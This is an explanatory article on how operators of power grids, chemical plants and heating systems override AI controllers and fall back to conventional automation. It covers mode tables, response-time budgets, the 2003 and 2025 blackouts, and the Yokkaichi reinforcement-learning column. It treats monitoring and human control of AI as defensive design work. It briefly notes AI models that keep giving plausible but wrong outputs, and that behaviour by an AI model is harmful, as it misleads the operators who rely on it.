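# Emergency override of AI systems in critical infrastructure and the transition to a safe state

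## What an emergency override must specify

An emergency override takes control of a service away from an AI system and gives it to a person or a simpler device. Power grids, chemical plants, vehicle fleets, hospitals and water utilities need one wherever a learned model chooses or carries out actions. In an invented example, a learned model helps run a district-heating plant in January. It forecasts the town's heat demand, sets the boilers, and runs the pump that moves fuel oil from the main store into a 15,000-litre day tank beside them. One night the tank's gauge sticks at 60%, and the model keeps the pump running because the reading shows that the tank has room. A second, independent gauge shows the operator that the level has passed the normal stop mark of 80% and is still rising. She has to take control of the pump from the model before the tank overflows and spills oil next to the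 hot boilers.

The *AI layer* is the part of a service in which a learned model recommends or carries out actions. It sits above the equipment and the *conventional automation*, which is fixed, non-learned control such as a feedback loop, a timetable or a rule set. An *override* is an action by a person or an independent device that replaces or blocks what the AI layer would do. It is meant to bring the service to a *safe state*, a condition of the whole service in which harm is acceptably unlikely and which the service can hold for a stated time.

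### Stopping the model, stopping the equipment, keeping the service

The operator has three options, which people easily confuse. She can stop the model, but a pump drive that holds its last command will keep pumping until the tank overflows. She can stop the equipment, in which case the pump halts, the valve closes and the oil stays in the tank. But the boilers burn 2,000 litres an hour from a tank that holds a little over 12,000, so the town loses its heat some six hours later. Or she can keep the service going without the model. A float switch and a fixed rule then refill the tank, and a table of outdoor temperatures sets the boilers, as it did before the model.

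Each of these needs its own control. IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants, requires by default a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that is independent of the logic solver (the computer that decides when to trigger a shutdown). The standard covers conventional protection and does not address learned models, but the same principle applies to them, because a stop button whose signal passes through the model's own computer is only as reliable as that computer.

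### Where a stop is safe

Stopping is nearly always the right response for a metal press, because a stationary ram hurts nobody, but it can be dangerous in other systems. If a ventilator stops, the patient can't breathe. A power grid must continuously match generation to demand, so a sudden stop in one part disturbs the rest. A car that stops in a fast lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it.

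*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines four terms for how a system responds to a given fault. A system is *fail-safe* if it gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it stays safe. It is *fail-operational* if it stays safe and keeps working at full nominal performance, *fail-degraded* if it stays safe and keeps working at reduced performance, and *fail-unsafe* if it cannot stay safe. The paper assigns a score o(f) to each combination of faults f. The score is 1 when the system is safe and working, 0 when it is safe and not working, and −1 otherwise. When the score is 1, the remaining performance determines whether the system is fail-operational or fail-degraded. Because each score applies to a particular f, "the pump is fail-safe" is incomplete unless it specifies which faults it covers. A single fault combination that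 the designers failed to cover is enough to invalidate the label for the whole system.

The label also depends on whether it is applied to a component or to the whole system. The paper's example, which needs no AI, is a steering system with two electric motors under purely electronic control. When one motor develops a fault, it drops to zero torque, so the motor is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Likewise, a pump in the heating plant that stops on a fault is fail-safe, but whether the town's heat supply is safe depends on what else can fill the tank.

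A safe state has to be judged together with the states of the systems around it. Automotive standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle enters when it cannot finish a trip, and *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* points out that this condition may still carry more risk than anyone has accepted. According to the IEC, some safe states in process plants last only while something keeps controlling the process, whether for a short time or indefinitely. States that are safe individually can also create a new hazard when they occur together, as when several vessels vent into the same flare. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act physically, concludes that no response is safe in every situation, because an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a person or holding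 something hot. Such a robot may need to set down its load or retreat before it stops.

### Emergency modes as a state machine

An operator at three in the morning should not have to work out what "AI off" means for each pump. The usual remedy is to describe the service as a *state machine*, a list of modes of which exactly one applies at any time, with a stated rule for every move between them. An *emergency mode* is a defined way of operating with reduced or no AI authority. Four entries define it:

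- the *entry criterion*, the observable condition that puts the service into the mode
- the *exit criterion*, the condition that must hold, usually for a stated time, before the service leaves it
- the *service floor*, the minimum service that the plant must maintain in that mode, stated as a measurable quantity
- the *operator authority*, the actions that a named role may take in that mode without further approval.

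For the heating plant the list might look like this. Each exit leads one row up.

| Mode | Entry criterion | Exit criterion | Service floor | Operator authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: the AI layer acts | Every check below passes | Any entry criterion below | 80 °C water to the whole network | Move to any mode below |
| Advisory-only | Heat forecast wrong by over 10% for 30 minutes | Error under 5% for 24 hours | 80 °C to the whole network | Accept or reject each recommendation |
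| Conventional automation | Tank gauges differ by over 5 points, or model silent for 60 seconds | Gauges within 2 points for 12 hours; supervisor agrees | 70 °C to the whole network | Adjust settings within fixed limits |
| Manual | Conventional automation fails, or operator judges it unsafe | Automation passes a test and runs for 4 hours under watch | 70 °C to the hospital, 55 °C elsewhere | Start or stop any pump or boiler |
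| Fuel trip | Independent switch detects oil at 82% | Cause found, level below 80%, person resets at the tank | 70 °C to the hospital for 6 hours | As in manual, but no fuel pumping |

In *advisory-only mode*, the AI layer can recommend actions but cannot take them. Lower in the table, it can still run in *shadow mode*, with no effect on the service, so that engineers can compare its output with what the operators do. The service floor for the fuel trip lasts only six hours, so the plan needs another source of oil or heat before then.

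IEC has a comparable list for conventional safety systems. The specification must state the safe state for each protective function, the trip points, the response time, how to shut down by hand, how to reset, how often the system may trip without cause, and how operators will clear any bypass. IEC replaced the 2003 edition in 2016, and the consolidated text, IEC (2017), has clauses under the same headings, so anyone designing a plant now should use its wording. The 2003 list covers protective functions and contains no service floor, so the operator of the service has to add requirements such as how much heat a town still needs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that each monitored condition have a threshold, a named signal with an update rate, a required response with a deadline, and a stated authority that confirms or resolves the event.

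The authority set out in the table is sometimes too narrow for an emergency. *Break-glass access* is emergency permission to bypass normal access controls, limited in time, logged and reviewed afterwards; hospitals use it for patient records. At the heating plant, it might let the night operator raise a boiler limit for two hours when the engineer who normally approves such changes cannot be reached. The time limit keeps the bypass from becoming the normal setting if nobody clears it.

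### Why leaving is harder than entering

The plant enters advisory-only mode when the forecast error passes 10% and leaves when the error has stayed under 5% for a day. Engineers call this gap between thresholds *hysteresis*. With a single threshold at 10%, an error that moved between 9.9% and 10.1% would repeatedly switch control of the boilers back and forth, and at each handover both parties might assume the other has control. Learned models need a strict exit for a second reason. A model in advisory-only or shadow mode no longer acts on the plant, so its mistakes no longer disturb the data it sees, and a short spell of good forecasts is weak evidence of how it will behave once it controls the pumps again. But if the model can hardly ever meet the exit criterion, the plant stays stuck in a mode meant for a few days.

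Some modes should *latch*, meaning that they stay in force until a person resets them, because even a strict threshold can be met while the fault remains. After the fuel trip stops the pump, for example, the boilers draw the level down and the tank looks normal within the hour, but the gauge is still stuck. An automatic exit would restart the pump with the same fault. IEC makes latching the default. Once the safety system has put the process in a safe state, it must keep it there until someone initiates a reset, unless the specification says otherwise. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* applies the same idea to AI-driven machines. It says that operation should resume only after someone has resolved the condition and renewed the machine's authority to act, and that designers should cap the number of automatic recovery attempts.

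Restart rules get less attention than stop rules, by at least one count. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor et al., 2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. Eleven concerned override and shut-down, and four concerned starting the system or restarting it after a stop. One of the four, from an ISO standard, requires a deliberate restart from outside the space that people and the robot share, so that the person restarting the robot is not standing next to it. The count is only a rough guide, since each requirement was placed in a single category.

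Some modes should not latch. Leaving advisory-only mode by mistake does little harm, and operators who have to wake up for every reset will soon press the button without checking first.

### The time condition

An override that arrives late is no override. The *time to hazard* is the time between the start of a fault and the moment harm can no longer be prevented, and the whole response has to fit inside it:

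**detection + decision + actuation + settling < time to hazard**

Detection runs from the start of the fault until a person or device recognises it. Decision is the choice of response, actuation is the movement of the valve or switch, and settling is the time the service then takes to reach the safe state. For protective functions that work continuously and have no backup, IEC states that the time to detect the fault and perform the action must be less than the time for the hazardous event to occur.

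Industries use different names for these intervals and measure them from different points. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, measures from the failure to the hazardous event, which is close to the time to hazard. Vehicle engineers use a "fault tolerant time interval", which Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, a chip maker's engineering note, treats as similar to process safety time, while regretting that the standards don't share one vocabulary. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* (2022) measures only from when the process reaches the trip point, because it is often impossible to tell when a fault began. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade press, uses both starting points by splitting the interval into the time before the trip point and the time left after it. For the response, the OPC Foundation's *safety function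 response time* is the worst-case time from the sensor's signal until the equipment reaches its safe state, with errors and failures present. A designer who compares a response time measured from the alarm with a hazard time measured from the fault will overestimate the time available.

In the heating plant example, the gauge sticks at 60%, when the tank has room for another 6,000 litres. A small pump adds 150 litres a minute net of what the boilers burn, and a large one, for use before a cold snap, adds 2,000. The independent switch at 82% triggers the alarm after another 3,300 litres. The example assumes that the operator needs five minutes to notice the alarm, check the second gauge and decide.

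| Case | Detection | Decision | Actuation | Settling | Total | Time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pump, person decides | 1,320 s | 300 s | 35 s | 10 s | 1,665 s | 2,400 s |
| Large pump, person decides | 99 s | 300 s | 35 s | 10 s | 444 s | 180 s |
| Large pump, automatic trip | 99 s | 1 s | 35 s | 10 s | 145 s | 180 s |

With the small pump, the operator has time to decide, with twelve minutes to spare. With the large pump, she would have 36 seconds, and only the automatic trip is fast enough. A monitor that compares the two gauges and reacts to a difference of 5 points would raise the alarm earlier, after 23 seconds, but she would still have just under two minutes to decide, well short of five minutes.

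The automatic trip passes, but with less margin than a common rule of thumb requires. From the moment the switch operates, the response takes 46 of the remaining 81 seconds, or 57%, while the rule allows 50%. Dearden finds the rule somewhat arbitrary. He says a margin is needed because valves stick and sensors foul, which slows the response over the years, and the design must still meet the time limit just before overhaul. For clean equipment he suggests allowing 2% growth a year, which over ten years turns 46 seconds into 55. Where deposits can build up and there is no better data, he suggests 10% a year. The response then doubles to 92 seconds over the same period, and the oil overflows even though the valve still closes whenever someone tests it. Dearden therefore wants the periodic tests to measure response time. He offers his percentages as defaults, which a plant's own records should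 replace.

The decision term tends to be underestimated in AI-run services. An operator who has watched a model run the boilers for months needs time to work out what is happening. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover tell the person the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining. The alarm must come from outside the faulty part. Where safety depends on an operator's response to an alarm, IEC counts the alarm as part of the safety system and requires it to be independent of the ordinary controls.

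### Who can trigger an override, and the cost of being wrong

Only an automatic monitor can trigger the override when the time to hazard is short. People do better when the situation is ambiguous and they have minutes to decide. Mavridou and colleagues found a similar division in their requirements, where the machine detects a failure, a person typically chooses the response, and the two carry it out together.

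The front-line operator sees the plant before anyone else does and should not need permission to move it down the table towards less AI authority. Moving back up can wait for a supervisor, who can also order an override when trouble builds slowly across several shifts or sites. The operator should have authority to enter a defined mode, because a bare right to stop everything would be dangerous in a service that has to keep running. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and 2025 guidance from security agencies on AI in operational technology have begun to address this kind of human control. An outside authority can also trigger an override, as in the government shut-off of a commercial model in June 2026. It usually cannot see what the plant is doing at that moment, which is a good reason to have the conventional-automation mode ready before any order comes.

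Every trigger can miss an emergency or shut down a healthy service. Suppose a monitor at the heating plant checks the fuel system once an hour and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. It will cause about nine needless trips a year. If a real fault occurs once in five years, the operators will see about 44 false trips for each real one, and they will learn to reset the system before investigating. Requiring two sensors to agree before a trip reduces false trips, but one dead sensor can then prevent a trip in a real emergency. This is why IEC wants the specification to include a maximum rate of spurious trips, and why *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that evaluators count justified interventions separately from unnecessary interruptions.

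The balance can differ between modes. The threshold for moving to advisory-only mode can be low, because a needless move takes only some of the operator's attention. A needless fuel trip on a winter night starts a six-hour countdown, so its threshold should be as high as the time condition allows.

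## Power grids and their defined operating states

Power grids have real operating modes, unlike the invented ones in the heating plant example, and in the European Union they are defined by law. Commission Regulation 2017/1485 places every transmission grid in one of five states: normal, alert, emergency, blackout or restoration. The transmission system operator, the company that runs the high-voltage network of a country or region, must determine the current state in real time. These modes don't depend on AI, and investigators traced two large blackouts that tested such modes, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, to conventional software, equipment and procedures.

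### Five states and how a grid enters them

Tomas Dy Liacco, a control engineer, proposed the predecessor of this scheme in 1967, with preventive, emergency and restorative modes. Fink and Carlsen extended it in *Operating Under Stress and Strain* (1978) and tied each state to two sets of conditions, so an operator who knows the state knows what to repair first. The equality constraints hold when generation meets all demand. The inequality constraints hold when every voltage, line and transformer stays within its limits. Both sets hold in the normal and alert states, but in the alert state the grid no longer has the margin to survive the next fault. In an emergency, all customers still have power, but some equipment is beyond its limits. When neither set holds, the grid is "in extremis" and breaking apart. In the restorative state, the surviving equipment is back within its limits, but some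 customers are still without power.

Article 18 of the EU regulation has a similar structure but uses "blackout" in place of "in extremis" and adds thresholds. In the table, a contingency is the loss of a line, generator or other element that the operator has listed among the faults to prepare for.

| State | Entry criterion |
|---|---|
| Normal | All of these hold: voltages and power flows within limits; frequency within its range; reserves sufficient for every listed contingency; the grid would stay within limits after any of them, once operators had responded |
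| Alert | Voltages and flows within limits, and any one of: reserve capacity down by more than 20% for over 30 minutes with no way to compensate; frequency off target for too long; at least one listed contingency would break a limit whatever operators did |
| Emergency | Any one of: a limit violated; frequency outside the normal and alert criteria; a measure of the defence plan activated; control-room tools unavailable for more than 30 minutes |
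| Blackout | More than 50% of demand in the operator's area lost, or no voltage at all for at least three minutes, so that restoration plans start |
| Restoration | The operator, in the emergency or blackout state, has begun to carry out its restoration plan |

In continental Europe, where the target frequency is 50 Hz, a grid enters the alert state when the deviation stays above 0.1 Hz for more than five minutes, or above 0.05 Hz for more than fifteen. It enters the emergency state when the steady deviation exceeds 0.2 Hz.

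Most of these criteria are measurements or calculations, so the person on shift does not have to judge whether the situation is serious enough. The operator must recalculate at least every 15 minutes how each listed contingency would affect the grid. Activating any part of the defence plan, which contains the automatic measures against collapse, puts the grid in the emergency state by definition, so no operator can use these measures while formally remaining in normal operation. An operator whose problem affects a wide area must also inform all the others through a shared European data system. Belgium's operator, Elia, also publishes a notice on its website whenever the grid enters the emergency, blackout or restoration state, according to its *System State Notifications*.

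Article 18 sets criteria for entering each state but no separate criteria for leaving it, and it requires no minimum holding time. A grid therefore returns to the normal state as soon as the normal conditions hold, even if they have held for only a minute. This may be tolerable for voltages, which operators watch continuously, but it is a weak rule for a software tool that has just failed and recovered.

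### Thirty minutes without control-room tools

The last of the four emergency criteria is unusual because it can apply while every line is healthy and every customer has power. Article 24 lists the tools it covers:

- facilities for monitoring the state of the grid, including state estimation (software that reconstructs the condition of the whole network from incomplete measurements), and for controlling frequency
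- the means to switch circuit breakers, transformers and similar equipment
- communication with other control rooms
- tools for security analysis, which calculate what the next fault would do
- tools and communications for cross-border market operations.

If a failure makes the operator's tools unavailable for more than 30 minutes, the grid is in the emergency state. This makes sense because an operator who cannot see the grid can't know whether it is in the normal state. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the loss of one tool is enough or several have to fail together.

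Article 24 defines these tools by function, so it covers a learned model that performs the security analysis as well as a conventional program. If the model is the only means of doing that analysis, a 31-minute outage at its supplier is a grid emergency. If a conventional program runs beside it and operators can use it at once, the function is still available and they don't have to declare an emergency. The regulation requires operators to ensure the "availability, reliability and redundancy" of the listed tools and to keep a continuity plan for losing the critical ones. They must review the plan at least once a year and update it after any significant change. Replacing a conventional analysis program with a learned model would surely be a significant change.

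The rule doesn't catch an AI model that keeps producing plausible but wrong answers, because the half-hour limit starts only when the model is unavailable. An operator who notices the errors is right to switch the model off, but if nothing else can do its job, the grid will enter a different kind of emergency half an hour later. A grid that relies on a learned model therefore needs an additional entry criterion based on the quality of the model's output, like the heating plant's 10% forecast error, and a replacement that already works when the operator switches the model off.

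The better-known uses of AI in control rooms are forecasting and advice. Britain's system operator uses short-term solar forecasts from a machine-learning model developed with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit. In 2025 California's grid operator began a pilot of Genie, generative AI software that reads and analyses reports of equipment outages. Automated switching by learned agents has mostly been limited to research. RTE, the French operator, has organised competitions since 2019 in which such agents reconfigure a simulated network. Falling back from a forecast is fairly simple, because operators can return to an older forecasting method and hold more reserve. An agent that switches lines would be harder to replace, because whoever takes over inherits a network layout that the agent chose and the operators may not have studied. Neither Article 18 nor Article 24 mentions AI, so the duty to have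 a fallback comes from the general requirements for redundancy and a continuity plan.

### August 2003: an emergency that nobody declared

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows what the 30-minute rule is for. According to the 2004 final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 14:14. It was a conventional program that alerted operators when a line tripped or a voltage moved out of range, and it gave no sign that it had failed. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

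FirstEnergy's operators had several chances to discover that their alarms had failed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a high-voltage line that had tripped and reconnected, but the operators had received no alarm about it. The server that ran the alarm program failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. The computer staff received automatic messages and restarted the machines by 15:08. The alarms still didn't work, but the staff didn't check this with the control room. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345 kV lines sagged into trees and tripped. No operator told the computer staff that the system seemed to be frozen until about 15:42. When another major line tripped shortly before 16:06, the failure spread within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

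Under the European rule, the loss of the alarms at 14:14 would have put the grid in the emergency state at 14:44, 21 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped and more than 80 minutes before the cascade. The task force concluded that the last way to avert the blackout was to disconnect at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and that after about 15:46 even this may have been too late. Nobody tried this because the people in the control room did not know that the grid was in danger.

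The rule would not have been enough by itself, because someone has to notice the failure before the count to thirty can start. The usual remedy is a *heartbeat*, a test signal that the tool must return every few seconds to a separate device, which raises its own alarm when the signal stops. The signal has to pass through the function that operators rely on. FirstEnergy's restarted servers were running, so checking only whether they were running would have found nothing wrong. Operators can make the same mistake with an AI adviser that alerts them only when it detects a problem, because the absence of an alert looks like approval.

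Operators at MISO, which oversees the grid in much of the central United States, also had only a partial view of the grid that day. When MISO had trouble with its state estimator, an analyst switched off the function that ran it automatically every few minutes, corrected the error, and forgot to switch the function back on. The estimator was not fully working again until just after 16:00, which was too late to help.

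### What operators may do, and whom they may cut off

In the normal and alert states, a European operator can reschedule maintenance, adjust transformers, reroute power by switching lines, change voltage settings, and pay some generators to produce more and others less. If an action affects distribution companies or large users connected to the grid, the operator must first assess the effects with them. In the other states, it must coordinate with them only "to the extent possible". In both cases, the companies affected must carry out the operator's instructions. The operator may cut back already-sold cross-border capacity only in an emergency, and only if the operators on both sides agree and adjusting generation is not possible. It may also take actions the rules do not list if security requires them, but it must report and justify them to the regulator at least once a year. This power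 resembles break-glass access in its logging and review, but it has no time limit.

The strongest measure is *load shedding*, the deliberate disconnection of customers to keep the rest of the grid alive. European operators may order it manually in any operating state. North American operators reach it in stages, through the energy emergency alerts (EEA) of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards. *MISO Operating Procedures* (2022), from Entergy, a utility in MISO's area, matches the alerts to the steps the operator takes.

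| Alert | Aim | What operators do |
|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | Preserve operating reserves | Use all available resources; order idle generators to start; leave the reserves untouched |
| EEA 2 | Preserve supply to firm customers | Reduce demand through agreed programmes; use reserves; buy emergency energy; appeal to the public; prepare to shed load |
| EEA 3 | Keep the grid running | Disconnect firm customers, with rolling outages across a defined area |

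Firm customers are those who have not agreed to interruptions in return for a lower price. The alerts cover only energy shortages, which were not the problem in Ohio in 2003. NERC has a separate rule for the loss of control-room tools, which requires a control centre to report a complete loss of monitoring or control lasting 30 minutes. The European scheme defines a similar loss as an operating state, which gives operators a reason to act before anything else fails.

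When frequency falls quickly, there is no time for alerts, and relays disconnect customers by a fixed rule. In continental Europe, the first step comes at 49 Hz and disconnects about 5% of national demand. By 48 Hz, the total reaches about 45%. Relays and operators mostly disconnect whole *feeders*, the lines that supply a district, so they cannot easily spare one house and cut off its neighbour. Protecting particular users therefore depends on lists prepared in advance. A separate EU regulation on emergencies and restoration requires each operator's defence plan to include high-priority users and the terms for disconnecting them. NERC requires plans that keep manual load shedding away from circuits serving loads critical to the grid itself. Load shedding in Texas in February 2021 showed the need for this when it cut off gas facilities that fed power stations.

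In this sector, the service floor is mostly a list of circuits that stay on while the rest are switched off in rotation. The heating plant, by contrast, had a measurable minimum, such as 70 °C at the hospital. A clinic that is not on the list has no guaranteed supply unless it owns a generator.

### April 2025: an emergency plan for the wrong emergency

At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, after half an hour of disturbances, voltages on the Spanish grid were back within limits. Less than 90 seconds later the grids of Spain and Portugal had collapsed and more than 50 million people had no electricity. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and coordination centres investigated. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, summarises the panel's final report of 20 March 2026. The panel found many interacting causes and called the event the first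 of its kind.

Excess voltage caused the blackout. During the preceding half hour, power had twice begun to oscillate across the European grid. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this pushed voltages up, because lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the 472-page report, many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power, the component of alternating current that supports voltage without delivering energy, in fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. High voltage then tripped other plants, which also stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further.

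ENTSO-E's press briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence in seconds. Plants producing 355 MW disconnected at 12:32:57, another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and another 928 MW a second later. At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were disconnected. The operators had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, which could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use. The rest had to be switched in by hand, and operators had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. The separation from France came 24 seconds after the first large disconnection, so a response that included a human decision could not meet the time condition.

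Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but made no difference. It was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Disconnecting customers does little against high voltage and may even make it worse, because it takes load off the lines. Under Article 18, a voltage violation already counted as an emergency, but the defence plan had no measure fast enough to deal with one. Spanish rules also left almost no warning margin. They let the 400 kV grid reach 435 kV for short periods, while some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV and could disconnect as soon as the voltage passed that limit.

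The panel recommends automatic reactor switching and defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a report by the German technology outlet heise, also lists a lack of automation among the reasons the problem escalated. These measures do not require a learned model. A relay that connects a reactor above a set voltage is conventional automation, and such relays should remain in place underneath any AI layer that manages voltage.

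### Restoring a grid, and knowing when it is restored

A dead grid can restart from outside or from within. Neighbours can send power in over the border, or a *black-start* plant, one that needs no outside supply to start, can energise a small island of lines and customers. Operators then add demand in small blocks, so that the island's few generators can keep up, and join islands once their frequencies and voltages match. Spain and Portugal used both methods. ENTSO-E (2025) records the main steps, here in Spanish time:

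| Time | Step | Since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 13:35 | Part of the link between France and Spain live again | 1 h 2 min |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants running, after failed attempts | 3 h 38 min and 4 h 53 min |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal live | 6 h 3 min |
| 00:22 | Portuguese transmission grid restored | 11 h 49 min |
| About 04:00 | Spanish transmission grid restored | 15 h 27 min |

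Help from abroad mattered because attempts to restart the grid from within often failed. Power Magazine lists failed attempts in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, regions that all had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. Some black-start units were hard to start. Islands became unstable because renewable plants that operators couldn't control came back on their own. The transmission operators' telephones worked, but those of distribution companies and generators failed. The panel now wants realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, and at least 24 hours of voice communication and data links that do not depend on public networks. An AI tool intended for restoration would need the same independence. It would also have to work on a fragmented network with many measurements missing, conditions probably unlike those in its training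 data.

When the Spanish restoration ended depends on the measure used. By 22:00 operators were meeting almost 50% of Spanish demand, according to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine reporting on the government's inquiry. By 04:00 they had energised every substation on the Spanish transmission grid, but Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reports that 99.95% of demand was back at 07:00. The legal definition uses neither measure. EUR-Lex's *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration* defines the restoration state by its purpose, re-establishing operation and maintaining security, and gives no percentage. To count as normal under Article 18, the grid also needs enough reserves to withstand the next fault, and a system can supply nearly everyone well before it has them. A cautious override plan would therefore require energised equipment, supplied customers and restored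 reserves before any AI layer regains authority.

The blackout also stopped trains and traffic signals and disrupted telecommunications. A smaller outage in San Francisco in December 2025 similarly left robotaxis stuck in the road.

### Letting residents trigger the override

Grid rules give engineers the power to override, based on frequency, voltage and reserves. A learned controller could keep all three within limits during a shortage and still disconnect the same poor district every evening. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes making such unequal harm an entry criterion too and letting people outside the operating company act on it. The proposal covers electricity, heating and ventilation in public buildings, and traffic signals.

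It uses four kinds of monitor, and crossing any one threshold triggers an override. The first is a disparity ratio, which compares how much harm a designated group suffers with how much everyone else suffers:

**D = (harm to the group ÷ its demand) / (harm to others ÷ their demand)**

For load shedding, harm is the energy customers needed but did not receive. A value of 1 means burdens are equal relative to demand, and the suggested threshold is 1.2. The second monitor is a predicted hazard rate, with a threshold of 0.0001 per hour, or about one hazardous event in 14 months. The third is accessibility downtime, such as a lift out of service, with a limit of 30 minutes in 24 hours. The fourth is service quality, with thresholds that depend on the service. Mushkani offers these numbers as illustrations and wants each city to set its own.

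Authority to suspend the algorithm has three levels, each with a time limit. A duty engineer may pause it for up to four hours in immediate danger, even before the evidence is complete. A municipal controller may pause it for up to 72 hours when a monitor has crossed its threshold. For persistent harm, a civic board that includes community representatives may impose a hold of up to 30 days, with a plan to correct the harm and a public notice. Any resident may file a request, but only the controller or the board can grant it.

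A fallback that engineers have already validated then replaces the algorithm. For electricity, it has two parts. *Deterministic N-1 dispatch* runs the generators by fixed rules instead of machine learning, so that the grid can survive the loss of any single element. Rotating power cuts spread the shortage, with a cap on the disparity ratio and exemptions for feeders that serve clinics and lifts. This approach comes closer to a measurable minimum level of service than most load-shedding rules do.

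A fallback that keeps the ratio at or below the cap in every time step does not always keep it there over the whole period, although Mushkani offers a mathematical guarantee that it does. Suppose the fallback cuts both groups by 50% in the first hour and by 10% in the second, so that the ratio is 1 each time. The protected group needs 90 MWh in the first hour and 10 in the second, and the others need 10 and then 90. The protected group loses 46 MWh out of 100 and the others lose 14, a ratio of about 3.3. The guarantee does hold if both groups' demand rises and falls in the same proportion, but this is hardly true of clinics and households. A controller meant to limit the burden over a day has to keep a running total and correct for it.

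The tests took place only in simulation. In the electricity case, a synthetic day in 15-minute steps, the total cut was 76.5 MWh with and without the override. Customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 49.7 MWh under the original controller and 14.2 MWh with the override, and the disparity ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69. Other customers' losses rose from 26.8 to 62.3 MWh, so the override shifted the harm between groups without reducing the total. That may well be the right choice when the first group includes people on medical equipment. However, the formula that the original controller optimised already disadvantaged the protected group, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about real controllers. In the other two cases, one override spared older people in a community centre two hours of cold for about 1% more energy, and another cut pedestrians' median wait from 90 to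 56 seconds while adding six seconds to the average vehicle delay. City staff and community groups helped to choose the monitors and rehearsed the escalation in tabletop exercises, but they supplied no operating data and endorsed none of the thresholds.

The proposal also handles the end of an override poorly. Each override has a maximum duration, but the published procedure checks the monitors at every step and returns control to the algorithm whenever all of them are within bounds. Because the fallback itself reduces the disparity, control could switch between the algorithm and the fallback all day unless the exit has hysteresis or the override latches.

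## Chemical plants and data-centre cooling run by learned controllers

Mushkani tested the right to override only on simulated controllers, but learned controllers have run physical equipment for years. By 2018, Google was using one to control cooling in several data centres, and a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used one to control a distillation column since 2022. Both are cases of AI control, because a trained model chose the settings without a person approving each one.

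### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant drives the separation, and steam makes up any shortfall. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level, because a drifting level spoils the product. Steam use also has to be kept as low as possible. A sudden rain shower can cool the equipment enough to upset the heat balance.

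Conventional automation already ran most of the process. Its basic tool is the *PID controller*, a feedback loop that corrects a valve based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. A PID loop controlled the liquid level while operators set two waste-heat valves by hand, according to Chai (2026), *From Automation to Autonomy*, a presentation from Yokogawa, which makes the plant's control system. Engineers had tried to automate the two valves with fixed rules and with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a mathematical model of the process, but neither worked. Operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade-press report in Control Global of a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's owner.

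The AI layer took over these two valves and set their positions directly. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the algorithm, which uses *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The algorithm was first trained on a simulator of the plant, where a bad experiment could do no harm. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then compared the model's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and later with live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. For six months, the AI layer ran in advisory-only mode, and operators typed the recommendations they accepted into the control system themselves.

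The model then controlled the valves for 35 days (840 hours) without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited what it could do. The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and *interlocks*, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed active, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system.

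Returning to the ordinary control system meant controlling these two valves manually, because no other automation had ever managed them. An operator had to be available every 15 minutes and remember how to do the job. After several years of AI control, newer staff may never have done it, which is one reason for proposals that plants should prove they can run for 72 hours without AI. Manual control also raises steam use, by two thirds if the model uses 40% less steam than the operators did, as the companies report. The plant therefore has to keep enough boiler capacity for a mode it rarely uses.

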